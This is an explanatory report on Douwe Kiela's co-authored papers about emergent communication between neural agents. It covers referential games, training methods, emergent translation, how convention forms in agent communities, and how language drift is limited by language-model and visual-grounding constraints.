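# Douwe Kiela's co-authored research on emergent communication between AI agents

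## What is emergent communication, and what did Kiela's papers ask?

Emergent communication is the study of signalling systems that agents develop because a shared task rewards them for it. The agents in this report are neural networks. A researcher sets up a game that two or more of them can win only by passing information to each other, lets them play it many thousands of times, and then examines the messages they settled on. Some researchers want to know how languages start and change. Others want to build programs that can work with people, and they doubt that a program can learn all it needs about conversation by imitating recorded text, since people use words to get things done.

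Douwe Kiela co-wrote several papers in this field between 2017 and 2019. Three of them cover how agents come to understand one another's language and how they can lose the one they started with. *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication* (Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho, Jason Weston and Kiela, 2017) trained agents that speak different human languages, and was presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2018. *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Laura Graesser, Cho and Kiela, 2019) studied communities of agents that invent their own languages. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) studied agents that start out in English and move away from it. Both 2019 papers appeared at that year's Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). Lee, Graesser and Cho were at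 New York University, and Kiela was a research scientist at Facebook AI Research. AI Engineer's conference biography, *Douwe Kiela*, now lists him as a Google DeepMind researcher. Babu and Cai (2026), in *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says*, cited one unnamed source for his move there from his company, Contextual AI.

### The referential game

Most experiments in the field are versions of the referential game, in which a speaker describes something and a listener must pick it out from several candidates. For example, the candidates might be pictures of a lion, an elephant and a kettle. The speaker knows that the lion is the target and sends one symbol from a fixed list of three. The listener receives the symbol, sees the same pictures in shuffled order without being told which is the target, and points at one. Both agents get 1 point if it points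 at the lion and 0 otherwise. Then a new round begins with a new target.

At first the symbols mean nothing, and the pair wins about a third of its rounds by luck. With practice the agents develop a protocol, which is the mapping between messages and meanings that a group of agents uses, whether or not people can read it. For example, the three symbols might be the strings "lion", "elephant" and "kettle". The table gives four protocols that the pair might develop with these strings, and the share of rounds that each would win if the listener had learned it too.

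| Protocol | Sent for the lion | Sent for the elephant | Sent for the kettle | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | "lion" | "elephant" | "kettle" | all |
| Swapped | "kettle" | "lion" | "elephant" | all |
| Lumped | "lion" | "lion" | "kettle" | two thirds |
| Random | any | any | any | one third |

The lumped protocol loses points because the listener has to guess between the lion and the elephant. The swapped protocol earns a perfect score, as does each of the six ways to match three symbols to three pictures one to one, including English. With 100 symbols to choose from, there are 100 × 99 × 98, or 970,200, perfect one-to-one codes for the same three pictures, before counting codes with synonyms. The reward encourages the agents to tell the pictures apart but doesn't depend on which symbol goes with which picture, so an experimenter who wants English has to introduce it some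 other way.

### Where the game came from

The philosopher David Lewis described the ancestor of this game in his book *Convention* (1969). In his signalling game, a sender observes some state of the world and signals it to a receiver. *ReferentialGym* (2020), a later catalogue of such games, describes it as the first to focus on efficient communication. Game theorists then studied the same set-up as "cheap talk" and found that it has several stable outcomes, some with a precise language, some with a vague one and some with none. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) recounts that in Luc Steels's later "Talking Heads" experiment, two robots left to interact freely developed a language that was little like any human one.

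Deep learning made the simulations much richer. In their survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), Angeliki Lazaridou and Marco Baroni describe agents built from standard network components that handle thousands of possible referents in realistic images. They had worked with Peysakhovich on an early and influential example, *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), a paper for ICLR 2017. In each game, the speaker saw two photographs drawn from a set of 463 everyday concepts, was told which one was the target, and could send a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. After 50,000 training games, every version of the speaker-listener pair won at least 99% of its test games.

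One type of speaker won using only two symbols, even when it had 100 available, and the two seemed to roughly separate living things from non-living ones. This code would be a very poor vocabulary for anything else, but it can be enough for the game because the speaker sees both photographs, so a symbol can work as a comparison (in effect, "the more animal-like one").

To make the code readable, Lazaridou and colleagues had the speaker alternate between playing the game and practising the ordinary names of objects in labelled photographs. When the target was an object it had practised naming, the speaker sent that name 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. The researchers then moved the agents to a different set of images, most of which did not clearly show any of the practised objects. People who were shown each pair of images with the speaker's word picked the right image 68% of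 the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For a stretch of sea, for example, the speaker had sent "dolphin". The readable words came from the human labels used in the naming practice, which is a simple form of grounding, or tying words to something outside language.

Other groups had reported that readable languages arose without any human examples. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, studied what this requires. They used 64 objects, each with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles. One agent saw an object, and the other asked questions to find out two of its attributes. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and sent a code for the whole object. The pair won almost every training game but only 25.6% of games with new objects, because they had no codes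 for them.

Cutting the vocabulary to three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, as a person designing the language might, did not fix this. The same answer symbol still meant different things in different rounds. Each symbol came to stand for one attribute value, given the question, only when Kottur and colleagues cut the answer symbols to four and also wiped the answering agent's memory between rounds. The agents earned near-perfect training rewards under all of these conditions, so the reward alone could not have produced the more orderly language. The restrictions made it more orderly, but it was still a code and not English.

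Kiela's first work on such games was *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* (2017), written with Evtimova, Drozdov and Cho. It used a longer version of the game, in which one agent received a picture of a mammal and the other a set of written descriptions. The two exchanged strings of zeros and ones until the second agent was ready to choose a description.

### Why words are hard to train through

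Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation. After each attempt, a program measures the error and works backwards through the network to calculate how a slight change in each weight (an adjustable number in the network) would alter that error. It then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. This method requires every step of the calculation from the weights to the error to be smooth.

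When the message is discrete, backpropagation cannot carry information about the listener's mistakes back to the speaker. Suppose the speaker, looking at the lion, gives its three symbols probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and draws the first. If a slight change in the weights raises 0.5 to 0.501, the same random draw will almost always produce the same symbol, so the listener receives the same input and the error does not change. In the rare case where the draw produces a different symbol, the error jumps. Neither case gives a usable slope. Agents that exchanged continuous numbers would avoid the problem, but in the translation paper Lee and colleagues allowed only sequences of discrete symbols.

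One way round the break is a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that makes sampled outputs more likely when they earn more reward than expected. Its basic form is REINFORCE. Write p(m) for the probability that the speaker sends message m, and r(m) for the reward that follows. The speaker should maximise its expected reward, the sum of p(m) × r(m) over all messages. The gradient of p(m) equals p(m) times the gradient of log p(m), so the gradient of the whole sum is

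Σ p(m) × r(m) × ∇ log p(m).

This is an average over messages the speaker would send anyway, so a program can estimate it by letting the speaker send messages and recording the scores, without differentiating through the listener.

In practice, researchers replace r with (r − b), where the baseline b is the reward they would expect. In the lion game, a beginner's baseline is about one third. A win then raises the probability of the symbol with a weight of two thirds, and a loss lowers it with a weight of one third. Graesser and colleagues trained a small part of each agent to predict this baseline. The method's weakness is that it provides little feedback. A ten-word message gets a single score, with no indication of which word helped, and the learner needs many samples to average out the luck.

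The Gumbel-softmax estimator instead passes approximate gradients through the choice of a word, so that speaker and listener can train together. To choose a word, the program can add a certain kind of random noise, called Gumbel noise, to the logarithm of each word's probability and take the word with the largest result. This selects each word with exactly its assigned probability. Taking the largest has no usable gradient, so the estimator replaces that step with a softmax, a smooth formula that gives the largest entry most of the weight and the others a little. In the "straight-through" version, which Lee and colleagues used for translation, the listener still receives one definite word, and the program uses the softmax only to compute the gradients.

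The gradients are therefore slightly wrong, because they are computed for a blend of words that the speaker never sent. But they give the speaker detailed feedback on how each word affected the listener. In preliminary experiments with the same agents, REINFORCE converged much more slowly. However, REINFORCE needs only a score, so it also works when the score comes from a person or a non-differentiable program.

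### Agents that already know English

One remedy for unreadable codes is to teach the agents a human language before the game starts. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) tried this with bargaining. Two agents had to divide a few books, hats and balls, and neither knew how much the other valued each item. The team, based mainly at Facebook AI Research, first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then had it practise against a copy of itself, with the points it won as the reward.

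Lewis and colleagues mention in passing that the language diverged from human language when they updated both agents during practice, so they held one fixed. They also added a step of imitation training after every four steps of reward training. With these precautions, the practised agent beat the purely imitative one by an average of 7.1 points to 4.2. It became slightly worse at predicting what people write, with its perplexity on test dialogues rising from 5.47 to 5.86 (higher perplexity means poorer prediction). The researchers caution that the rise need not mean worse English, because the agent may have made different choices about what to say.

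The researchers ran into language drift, in which a trained agent's messages move away from the human language it started with, in form or in meaning. In the drift paper, Lee and colleagues illustrate both kinds with a speaker that has to convey two elephants and a lion. If it sends "floopy globber", the form has drifted. If it sends a fluent sentence about democracy, and the listener has learned to interpret that as two elephants and a lion, the meaning has drifted but the form is intact. A person reading the messages would notice the first kind at once but might well miss the second.

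### Three sources of language

The translation, community and drift papers differ in where the agents' language comes from. In the translation paper, each speaker learns from human captions while also learning the game. It is trained both to match what a person wrote about a picture and to help the listener find that picture, so learning from the captions moves its messages closer to a real language. Lee and colleagues asked whether two such agents, one speaking English and the other German, for example, would learn to translate using pictures instead of translated text.

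The agents in the community paper start with no language of their own. They can read short English captions, since the game is to choose the right one, but they send each other eight-digit strings of zeros and ones. The 256 possible messages have no meaning at first. This let Graesser and colleagues ask how a shared code arises in a group and what happens when two groups with different codes meet, and it hardly matters for these questions whether people can read the code.

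In the drift paper, by contrast, the agents first learn English from translated text. They then train to translate French into German, with English as the pivot (intermediate) language, and are rewarded only for the final German translation. Lee and colleagues asked whether the agents would keep using English for the intermediate step and, if not, what could make them do so. They chose translation because, unlike negotiation, it provides a correct English sentence to check each message against.

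That check relies on BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human reference. The translation paper uses it too. BLEU is based on how many of the translation's single words and two-, three- and four-word runs also occur in the reference, with a lower score for translations that are too short. It does not measure meaning. If the reference is "a child is sitting on a rock", the sentence "a kid sits atop a boulder" means nearly the same, yet only two of its six words match (both of them "a") and none of its two-word runs. "A child is sitting on a sock" matches on six of seven words and five of six two-word runs. BLEU can therefore give a low score to a harmless paraphrase and miss a wrong word that changes the meaning, which is the kind of drift a reader would most want to catch.

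## What happens when agents with different languages have to communicate?

Most translation programs learn from parallel text (sentences paired with their translations), but many languages have little of it. In the translation paper, Lee and colleagues trained their agents without it. The English agent learned from pictures with English captions, and the Japanese agent from other pictures with Japanese captions. No training picture had captions in both languages, so the agents could connect the languages only through what the pictures showed.

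### One round of the translation game

Suppose the English agent describes a picture of a dog catching a frisbee. A network called an image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, or vector. A second network, the speaker module, turns the vector into an English sentence, one word at a time. The Japanese agent receives this sentence and two pictures, one of the dog and one of, say, a parked bus. Its own image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and its English encoder turns the sentence into a vector of the same length. The agent then picks the picture whose vector is closer to the sentence's. The agents also swap roles, so the Japanese agent describes one of its own pictures.

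Training reduces two measures of error, or losses. The speaker loss is the sum of −log p over the words of a caption that a person wrote for the picture, where p is the probability the English agent gives each word after seeing the picture and the earlier words. The loss is low when the agent gives the caption's words high probabilities.

The listener loss is low when the sentence's vector is close to the right picture's. For each picture, the program calculates the mean squared difference d between the picture's vector and the sentence's, and gives the picture a score of 1/d. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is −log of the right picture's probability. For example, if the right picture is a dog with a d of 0.5 and the other is a bus with a d of 2, the scores are 2 and 0.5, the dog's probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If training lowers the dog's d to 0.25,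 its probability rises to 0.97 and the loss falls to 0.03. In the basic version, the listener loss trains both agents and the speaker loss trains only the speaker.

The agents learn to translate as a by-product of their training. To translate "a dog catches a frisbee", the Japanese agent runs the sentence through its English encoder. Training has brought the resulting vector close to the one its image encoder would produce for a picture of that scene. The agent's speaker module can already describe picture vectors in Japanese, so it can describe the sentence's vector the same way, without an actual picture.

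If this explanation is right, translation should fail when an agent uses unrelated vectors for listening and speaking. Lee and colleagues tested this with English and Japanese. Normally each agent uses one image encoder both to describe its own pictures and to match foreign sentences to pictures. In the test, each agent had a separate encoder for each job. These agents played the game as well as the standard ones but translated far worse, so game scores alone would not have revealed the problem. The Japanese agent could still match an English sentence to the right picture, but its speaker module had learned to read a different set of vectors, in which the same numbers could stand for something else.

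### How well the agents translated

In a simpler version of the game, the agents sent single words for 500 common concepts in six languages. Their first choice of translation was right 56.39% of the time, averaged over 30 translation directions. The best alternative method, which matched words by the similarity of their pictures without the game, was right 53.00% of the time. The pictures therefore accounted for most of the result, but they could also cause errors. Most pictures for the English word "fox" showed a person, so the German agent's nearest words to "fox" included "celebrity" and "girl".

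For whole sentences, the table gives BLEU scores for the best version of the communicating agents, the best non-communicating method that also had no parallel text, and a model trained on parallel text.

| Test | Communicating agents | Best method without communication | Trained on parallel text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Japanese | 35.25 | 33.10 | 38.55 |
| Japanese to English | 24.61 | 23.61 | 28.36 |
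| English to German, separately written captions (Multi30k Task 2) | 14.93 | 13.53 | 19.99 |
| English to German, professional translations (Multi30k Task 1) | 6.49 | 5.13 | 17.21 |

The agents came within 3.3 points of the parallel-text model from English to Japanese, where they had the most training data, but were almost 11 points behind on the professional German translations. The gap to the best systems was probably wider, because the parallel-text model was a fairly weak baseline. It lacked attention, a component already common in 2017 that lets a translation model look back at individual source words. The agents' training also used parallel text in a small way, because Lee and colleagues decided when to stop it based on translation scores on a validation set.

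Communication added only one to two points, and it is unclear how much of this came from the speaker adapting to the listener. The 35.25 came from agents whose speaker modules and image encoders had already learned from captions and then stayed fixed. Only the foreign-language encoders learned during the game, so the speakers received no feedback. When the image encoders could adapt too, both English-to-German scores rose by about a point or less, but the English-to-Japanese score fell to 33.01. Agents that learned everything from scratch scored 33.26, barely above the best method without communication. Lee and colleagues suggest that the listeners benefit because the generated captions are more numerous and varied than the human ones, which would help even if the speaker never changed.

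The agents did badly on news sentences, which Lee and colleagues used to test more abstract language. Given a German sentence about people swimming in the Dead Sea all year round, the model produced "a man is surfing in the ocean", which kept the reference to water but almost nothing else. However, most words in these sentences were missing from the model's training captions and were replaced with a marker for "unknown". The test therefore doesn't show whether the agents did badly because the ideas were abstract or because their vocabulary was small.

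The paper's abstract also states that agents in a multilingual community learn to translate "better and faster" than agents in a pair. Lee and colleagues trained an English, a German and a French agent together. When the English and German speakers saw twice as many captions as they would have in a pair, the average BLEU over the six translation directions was 6.49, compared with 4.75 for pairs. When the community had the same amount of training data as a pair, the average was 4.86, with gains in four directions and losses in two, so the clear improvement came with the extra data. The claim about speed is better supported, because the equal-data community improved as quickly as the pair even though each combination of languages got only a share of the practice.

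Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tried a similar game in *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, starting from a much stronger model, mBART, which had already learned from text in 25 languages. Their baseline used back-translation, in which a model translates sentences and then learns to recover the originals from its own translations. Adding a picture game like Lee and colleagues' changed the average BLEU score by between −5% and +3% for Chinese, German and Nepali paired with English, but lowered it from 2.95 to 0.04 for Sinhala.

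In a second version, the speaker received an English caption instead of a picture, and the listener still had to find the picture. This version beat the baseline for all four languages, though the gains were small, from 0.03 points for German to 0.68 for Chinese. Nepali had the largest proportional gain, 15% from a low starting score. These figures are the best of three runs, and Downey and colleagues observed large differences between runs. They suspect that the first version failed because the vectors the speaker learned to read from pictures did not resemble those the listener learned to produce from text. This is roughly what we would expect from the test with separate image encoders.

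Pictures can also help people translate codes that agents invent. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) trained a translator on agents' messages from picture games and a separate collection of English captions, without pairing the two. The translations usually named the main object but lost finer details, with average BLEU scores between 6 and 9 depending on the game. A translator's performance on messages from one run did not carry over to those from another, because each run produced its own protocol.

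### How a group comes to share a code

The community paper studies what happens when agents with such private codes have to play together. Each picture in its game shows one small coloured shape, such as a green triangle. The two agents see different parts of a randomly divided picture, and in more than 80% of cases only one of them can see the shape. Each agent chooses one of ten captions, sends the other an eight-digit message, and then chooses again. They win if both final choices are right.

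Graesser and colleagues reward the agents for how much the messages improve their choices. Each agent chooses once before exchanging messages and once after, scoring 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. Both agents then receive the sum of their changes in score. If the agent that sees the triangle is right both times and its partner goes from wrong to right, each receives 1. If both are right both times, each receives 0 because the messages made no difference. This reward produced a higher success rate than one based only on the final choices.

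Two agents trained together won most of their games without learning a common code. When Graesser and colleagues had an agent play against a copy of itself, a test called self-play, the success rate fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten captions. An agent in a pair never hears its own messages, so it can send one code and understand another. In groups of three or more, the agents did as well in self-play as with each other, and the researchers concluded that a shared language emerges only with more than two users.

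Later work supports the result for three agents but adds a condition. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), groups of three also came to use their signals in the same way almost all the time. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, show that adding agents doesn't produce a shared language if their roles are fixed. They trained groups of ten to 95% success at telling photographs of celebrities apart. Two agents chose the same symbol for the same scene 74% of the time when every agent both spoke and listened, but 16% of the time when half only spoke and half only listened, because the listeners learned each speaker's private code. Graesser and colleagues' agents all speak and listen, which is probably why their groups converged.

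The results for larger groups are mixed. Graesser and colleagues tested groups of up to ten agents and found that each agent needed about the same amount of practice regardless of group size. Toquebiau and colleagues found about 92% agreement on symbols among 1,000 agents. By contrast, *Emergent Communication under Varying Sizes and Connectivities* reports that agents in groups of up to hundreds of members began to speak dissimilar languages while communicating as successfully as before.

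Larger human communities tend to have more systematic languages, but *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) found no consistent benefit from simply adding more neural agents. According to *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022), the human pattern appeared only when the agents also learned at different speeds. Whether a simulation reproduces a fact about human language can therefore depend on a training setting that has no obvious human counterpart.

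### When two communities meet

To study contact, Graesser and colleagues trained two communities of ten agents separately, then linked some agents in one community to agents in the other. Connectivity is the chance that any given cross-community pair is linked, so at 0.2, about 20 of the 100 possible pairs would play together. The table shows how often agents from different communities won after 200,000 plays, with games between communities twice as frequent as games within them.

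| Connectivity | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success between communities | 42.1% | 51.1% | 65.55% | 66.65% | 66.3% |

Increasing the number of links between the communities from about 10 to about 20 made a large difference, and further links added almost nothing. The frequency of contact also mattered. At a connectivity of 0.2, success was only 52.4% when games between communities were half as frequent as games within them. Agents with no link to the other community learned to communicate with it by playing with neighbours that had such links. There were probably few of these agents, since only about one in ten would have no link at a connectivity of 0.2 if the program draws each link independently.

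The researchers then varied the size of the second community from three to ten agents. To see which code had survived, they had the agents play with saved copies from before the contact. When one community was clearly larger, the agents communicated almost perfectly with that community's saved copies and hardly at all with the smaller community's. When the communities were equal or nearly equal in size, the agents could partly communicate with both communities' copies.

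Graesser and colleagues compare these mixed codes to creoles, languages that develop from contact between two or more others. They report that the mixed codes are less complex, as some linguists think creoles are. They measure complexity by the entropy of an agent's choice of message, −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m), where p(m) is the probability of sending message m in a given situation. For a red circle, an agent that always sends the same message has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally likely to send any of four messages has an entropy of 2 bits.

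This entropy is a poor measure of how complex a language is. A code with a different fixed message for each of the game's 56 combinations of shape and colour would score zero, as would a code with one message for everything. An untrained agent sending random messages would score close to the maximum. Entropy can also fall because further training makes an agent more certain, although the training includes a small bonus for keeping entropy high. Certainty alone doesn't easily explain why entropy fell further between equal communities, since success rose at a similar pace in all the groups. The result may mean that equal contact leaves agents with fewer ways to express the same thing. Entropy doesn't measure grammar, which is central to the debate over whether creoles are simpler, and the researchers did not show that these eight-digit messages have any.

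The comparison with dialects has better support. Graesser and colleagues linked five communities in a chain, so that each communicated only with its neighbours. Agents from neighbouring communities came to understand each other almost as well as agents from the same one, while those from opposite ends did little better than chance. Doubling the size of the middle community made the three central languages more alike, but the most distant communities understood each other less well. When the researchers linked every community to every other, the differences disappeared, which is good evidence that the chain had caused them.

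The pattern resembles that of the Scandinavian dialects the paper cites, where people near a border often understand each other but people far apart may not. But the Scandinavian languages grew apart from a common ancestor, while the agents' codes started out unrelated and partly merged.

Graesser and colleagues concluded in their January 2019 preprint that "intricate properties of language evolution need not depend on complex evolved linguistic capabilities". The abstract of the version published that November limits this to "at least some of" those properties, although the paper's conclusion keeps the stronger wording. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. The experiments show that simple agents can produce some of the patterns found among human languages, but not that human languages acquired them in the same way. The agents also had some human help, since they used word vectors learned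 from human text and an image network trained on labelled photographs.

### Conventions among language models

Researchers have since run similar experiments with language models, which already share a human language. Many of these experiments use the naming game, in which pairs of agents score points for choosing the same word but get no reward for agreement across the whole group. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the models that reached a common convention did so 2 to 28 times faster than the simple agents of the classical game.

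In one run from that study, six of the 24 agents were committed to a different word, and they replaced a convention that all 24 had held in 162 interactions. By contrast, Graesser and colleagues' smaller communities adapted to the larger ones because they could learn from every game. A minority that refuses to adapt may do much better, though this was a single run that the researchers chose as an illustration.

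Differences between groups can also arise without any agent changing how it writes. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) examined online communities of AI agents with distinct vocabularies and attributed the differences mainly to communities attracting agents that already wrote similarly. An apparent dialect is therefore weak evidence of language contact unless researchers also follow the individual agents, as they can in a controlled experiment.

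In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave language models a reason to invent a code by limiting how much they could write. One agent could see a sick alien and treat it, and the other had the instructions for treatment. The agents kept to English when they had 2,000 characters per round, but often developed terse codes when they had 150 and could discuss their performance between rounds. These codes differed from run to run. In one, "@L12gA" meant a gentle tone near all six faces of the alien for 12 seconds, starting from the left. These agents needed the discussion to develop their codes, whereas Graesser and colleagues' agents learned only from rewards and the correct captions.

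Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions. The more rounds newcomers had seen, the better they did, and some asked their partner what a symbol meant. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model that never developed a code of its own, could partly learn the codes invented by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

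## Why do agents trained for a goal drift away from English, and what limits the drift?

The agents that Lee and colleagues trained for the drift paper start out with English, so they have a human language to lose, unlike agents that invent a code.

### The translation game

In the game, Agent A translates a French sentence into English, and Agent B translates A's English into German. Each agent first learns its task from translated TED talks, so A's messages start out as ordinary English. The two then train together on Multi30k, a set of 30,000 pictures with captions in several languages.

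Suppose the French caption is "un enfant assis sur un rocher" (a child sitting on a rock). A sends a message, and B calculates how probable the correct German caption is, given that message. The logarithm of this probability is A's reward, and A learns from it by policy gradient. B learns to produce the correct German caption from A's message. This training does not use the English caption.

The researchers use the English caption only to measure drift. At any point they can use BLEU to compare A's message with the English caption and B's translation with the German one. If the German score rises while the English score falls, the agents are communicating successfully in something other than the English they started with.

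The set-up encourages drift because A gets no reward for articles or full stops that B doesn't need. Both agents also learn at the same time, which probably helps accidental word choices persist. If A happens to write "punk" in a sentence about a child, B learns to translate "punk" as "Kind" (child), and A gets a slightly higher reward the next time it uses the word that way.

Agent A also had no incentive to end its messages and tended to repeat the same word. BLEU falls as messages get longer, so Lee and colleagues limited each message to the length of the French sentence to distinguish this padding from other kinds of drift.

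### Two additions to the reward

To keep the messages close to English, the researchers added two terms to A's reward. With both in place, the reward for a message m is

R = log p_B(German | m) + β_LM × log p_LM(m) + β_G × log p_G(image | m).

The first term is B's success. The second, the language-model constraint, rewards messages to which a separate model of English assigns high probability. The third, the visual-grounding constraint, rewards messages from which a separate model can identify the matching image. The two β values weight the second and third terms.

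The table gives an example with invented numbers, using 0.1 for β_LM and 0.5 for β_G. It assumes B has already learned to read the first two messages as descriptions of a child on a rock. The best reward in each of the last three columns is the one closest to zero.

| Message | log p_B | log p_LM | log p_G | Reward for German only | With language model | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "punk punk sitting rock rock" | −4 | −60 | −4 | **−4** | −10 | −12 |
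| "a man is sitting on a chair" | −5 | −10 | −6 | −5 | **−6** | −9 |
| "a child is sitting on a rock" | −6 | −14 | −1 | −6 | −7.4 | **−7.9** |

The garbled message scores highest when only the German counts. Adding the language model lowers that message's score, but a fluent sentence about the wrong scene then scores highest. The accurate sentence scores highest only when the picture counts too. With the picture term but no language model, the garbled message would still score highest, at −6 against −6.5.

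### What happened to the English

The table gives the BLEU scores Lee and colleagues measured. The language model in these runs was trained on WikiText103, a standard collection of training text. The last four rows are averages of three runs.

| Training | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| None after the TED talks | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| B only, with A frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
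| The same, with grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| The same, with language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| The same, with both | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When A was rewarded only for the German, its English score fell by almost 15 points, more than half. Most of the improvement in German came from B getting used to captions, since the German score reached 22.37 with A frozen and rose only about two points more when A could change as well.

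In one run, A used "punk" in 15 of the 35 test sentences where the English caption had "child". No training text linked the two words, so the agents must have created the link during the game. For the child on the rock, A wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and B produced the correct German caption word for word. Someone who saw only the German would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the English. The code was less reliable for a toddler eating a snack at a table, which B's German described as a child reading a book.

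Both constraints improved the German as well as the English, so the agents did not need to drift to do well. A's vocabulary has about 20,000 entries, which allows roughly 10⁴³ different ten-word messages, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints help by narrowing this space to a more stable language. Sullivan and Koller have since proved in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) that limiting drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach in principle. The two results are compatible because the unconstrained agents were far below their maximum, given that a single model trained directly from French to German scored 30.73.

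### How much did the pictures help?

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, the language model limited drift much more than the visual grounding named in the title. The language model alone recovered about nine of the 15 points lost on the English score, while grounding alone recovered fewer than two. Adding grounding to a language model raised the score by between one and two points, depending on the text the language model had learned from.

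The choice of text for training the language model mattered at least as much as grounding. A model trained on MS COCO, a collection of picture captions, brought the English score to 25.05 without grounding, compared with 23.65 for WikiText103 with grounding. The German scores were almost the same. Part of the advantage may have little to do with drift. Agent A learned its English from talks, and a caption model rewards it for phrasing things as captions do, which also raises its BLEU score. Combining the caption model with grounding gave the best English score, 26.24, within a point of A's starting score.

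The gains from grounding are also close to the variation between runs. With WikiText103, the gain was 2.02, while the standard deviation over three runs was 1.25 without grounding and 1.91 with it. Lee and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but their test compared sentences from one typical run of each kind. It shows that those two trained agents differ, but is weaker evidence of how a new pair of runs would compare.

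A count of which words A kept gives better evidence for grounding. When the human translation of a TED talk contained an adjective, A's message included the same one 21% of the time with the language model alone and 33% with grounding added. For verbs the figure rose from 18% to 26%, while for determiners such as "the" it barely changed. The talks had no pictures, so what A learned from grounding carried over to text without them. The researchers found swaps like "punk" for "child" in the runs with the language model alone, but none in the runs with both constraints. Grounding therefore seems to protect meaning in particular, as they intended, although its effect on the overall score is small.

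The method needs a matching picture for every training sentence, which is easy to find for captions but hard for sentences about abstract subjects such as democracy. Lee and colleagues write that their findings apply generally to language models trained with policy gradients, but they tested only small recurrent networks on short descriptions of visible scenes.

The limit on message length also reduced drift before either constraint was added. Lu, Singhal and colleagues later rebuilt the game in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), using the Gumbel-softmax estimator instead of the policy gradient. Their agents' English score fell from 29.39 to 14.5 without the limit, but only to 23.41 with it.

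### The link with the KL penalty

The language-model constraint is closely related to the KL penalty, a cost on how far a model's output probabilities move from those of a reference model. Write P(m) for the probability that A sends message m for a given French sentence, and Q(m) for the probability that the language model assigns to it. The KL divergence between them is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(m) × log [P(m) / Q(m)] = −H(P) − Σ P(m) × log Q(m),

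where H(P) = −Σ P(m) × log P(m) is the entropy of A's messages. Multiplying by −β gives

−β × KL(P‖Q) = β × Σ P(m) × log Q(m) + β × H(P).

The first term on the right is the average reward from the language-model constraint. The second is an entropy bonus, which rewards varied messages. Lee and colleagues also used an entropy bonus, with weight α, to encourage A to explore. If α had equalled β, the two terms together would have been a KL penalty. They tuned the weights separately, which leaves an extra (α − β) × H(P).

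Lu and colleagues, who give this derivation, tested the KL penalty with and without its entropy term. With the full penalty, their agents did worse in both English and German than agents with no protection against drift. With only the language-model reward, they did better than the unprotected agents in both languages. The researchers' explanation is that rewarding variety pushes an agent to try unusual messages, which is how drift begins.

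The effect of a KL penalty depends on the reference model, so this does not make KL penalties a bad idea in general. The language model in the translation game had no access to the French sentence, so it rewarded any probable English, whatever A was supposed to be translating. As a result, A came to overuse common tokens, especially quotation marks, which are frequent in many collections of training text but rare in captions.

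Later training of language models normally uses a different reference. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) compared the model with a copy from before the reinforcement learning, given the same prompt. They subtracted β × log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] from the reward, where x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training and ρ the earlier copy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this form as typical, often with a model already trained on human examples as the reference.

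In the translation game, the equivalent would be a frozen copy of Agent A. It would give "punk" a very low probability after reading "enfant", so the penalty would discourage changes of meaning as well as bad grammar, even without pictures. Lee and colleagues did not include this comparison, which would have been a demanding test of what grounding adds.

Ziegler and colleagues found that when this kind of penalty let the model move further from the original, the model earned more reward but its text became less natural. Some later methods have loosened the restriction. *DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty for models that reason at length, on the grounds that they move far from their starting point anyway. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the one being trained.

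### Drift that leaves the words intact

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) sorts drift into three types, including structural and semantic drift, and proposes a way to measure each. Structural drift is a change in the form of the messages, measured by their low probability under a model of English. Semantic drift is a change in their meaning, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground, and is measured by their low probability under a language model that is also given the picture.

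The new type was pragmatic drift, in which the listener interprets a message differently than a person would. Lazaridou and colleagues measured it by comparing how often a trained listener and a human listener picked the correct one of two cartoon scenes. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess, but the trained listener chose correctly because the two agents had come to use the sentence to signal some other difference between the scenes.

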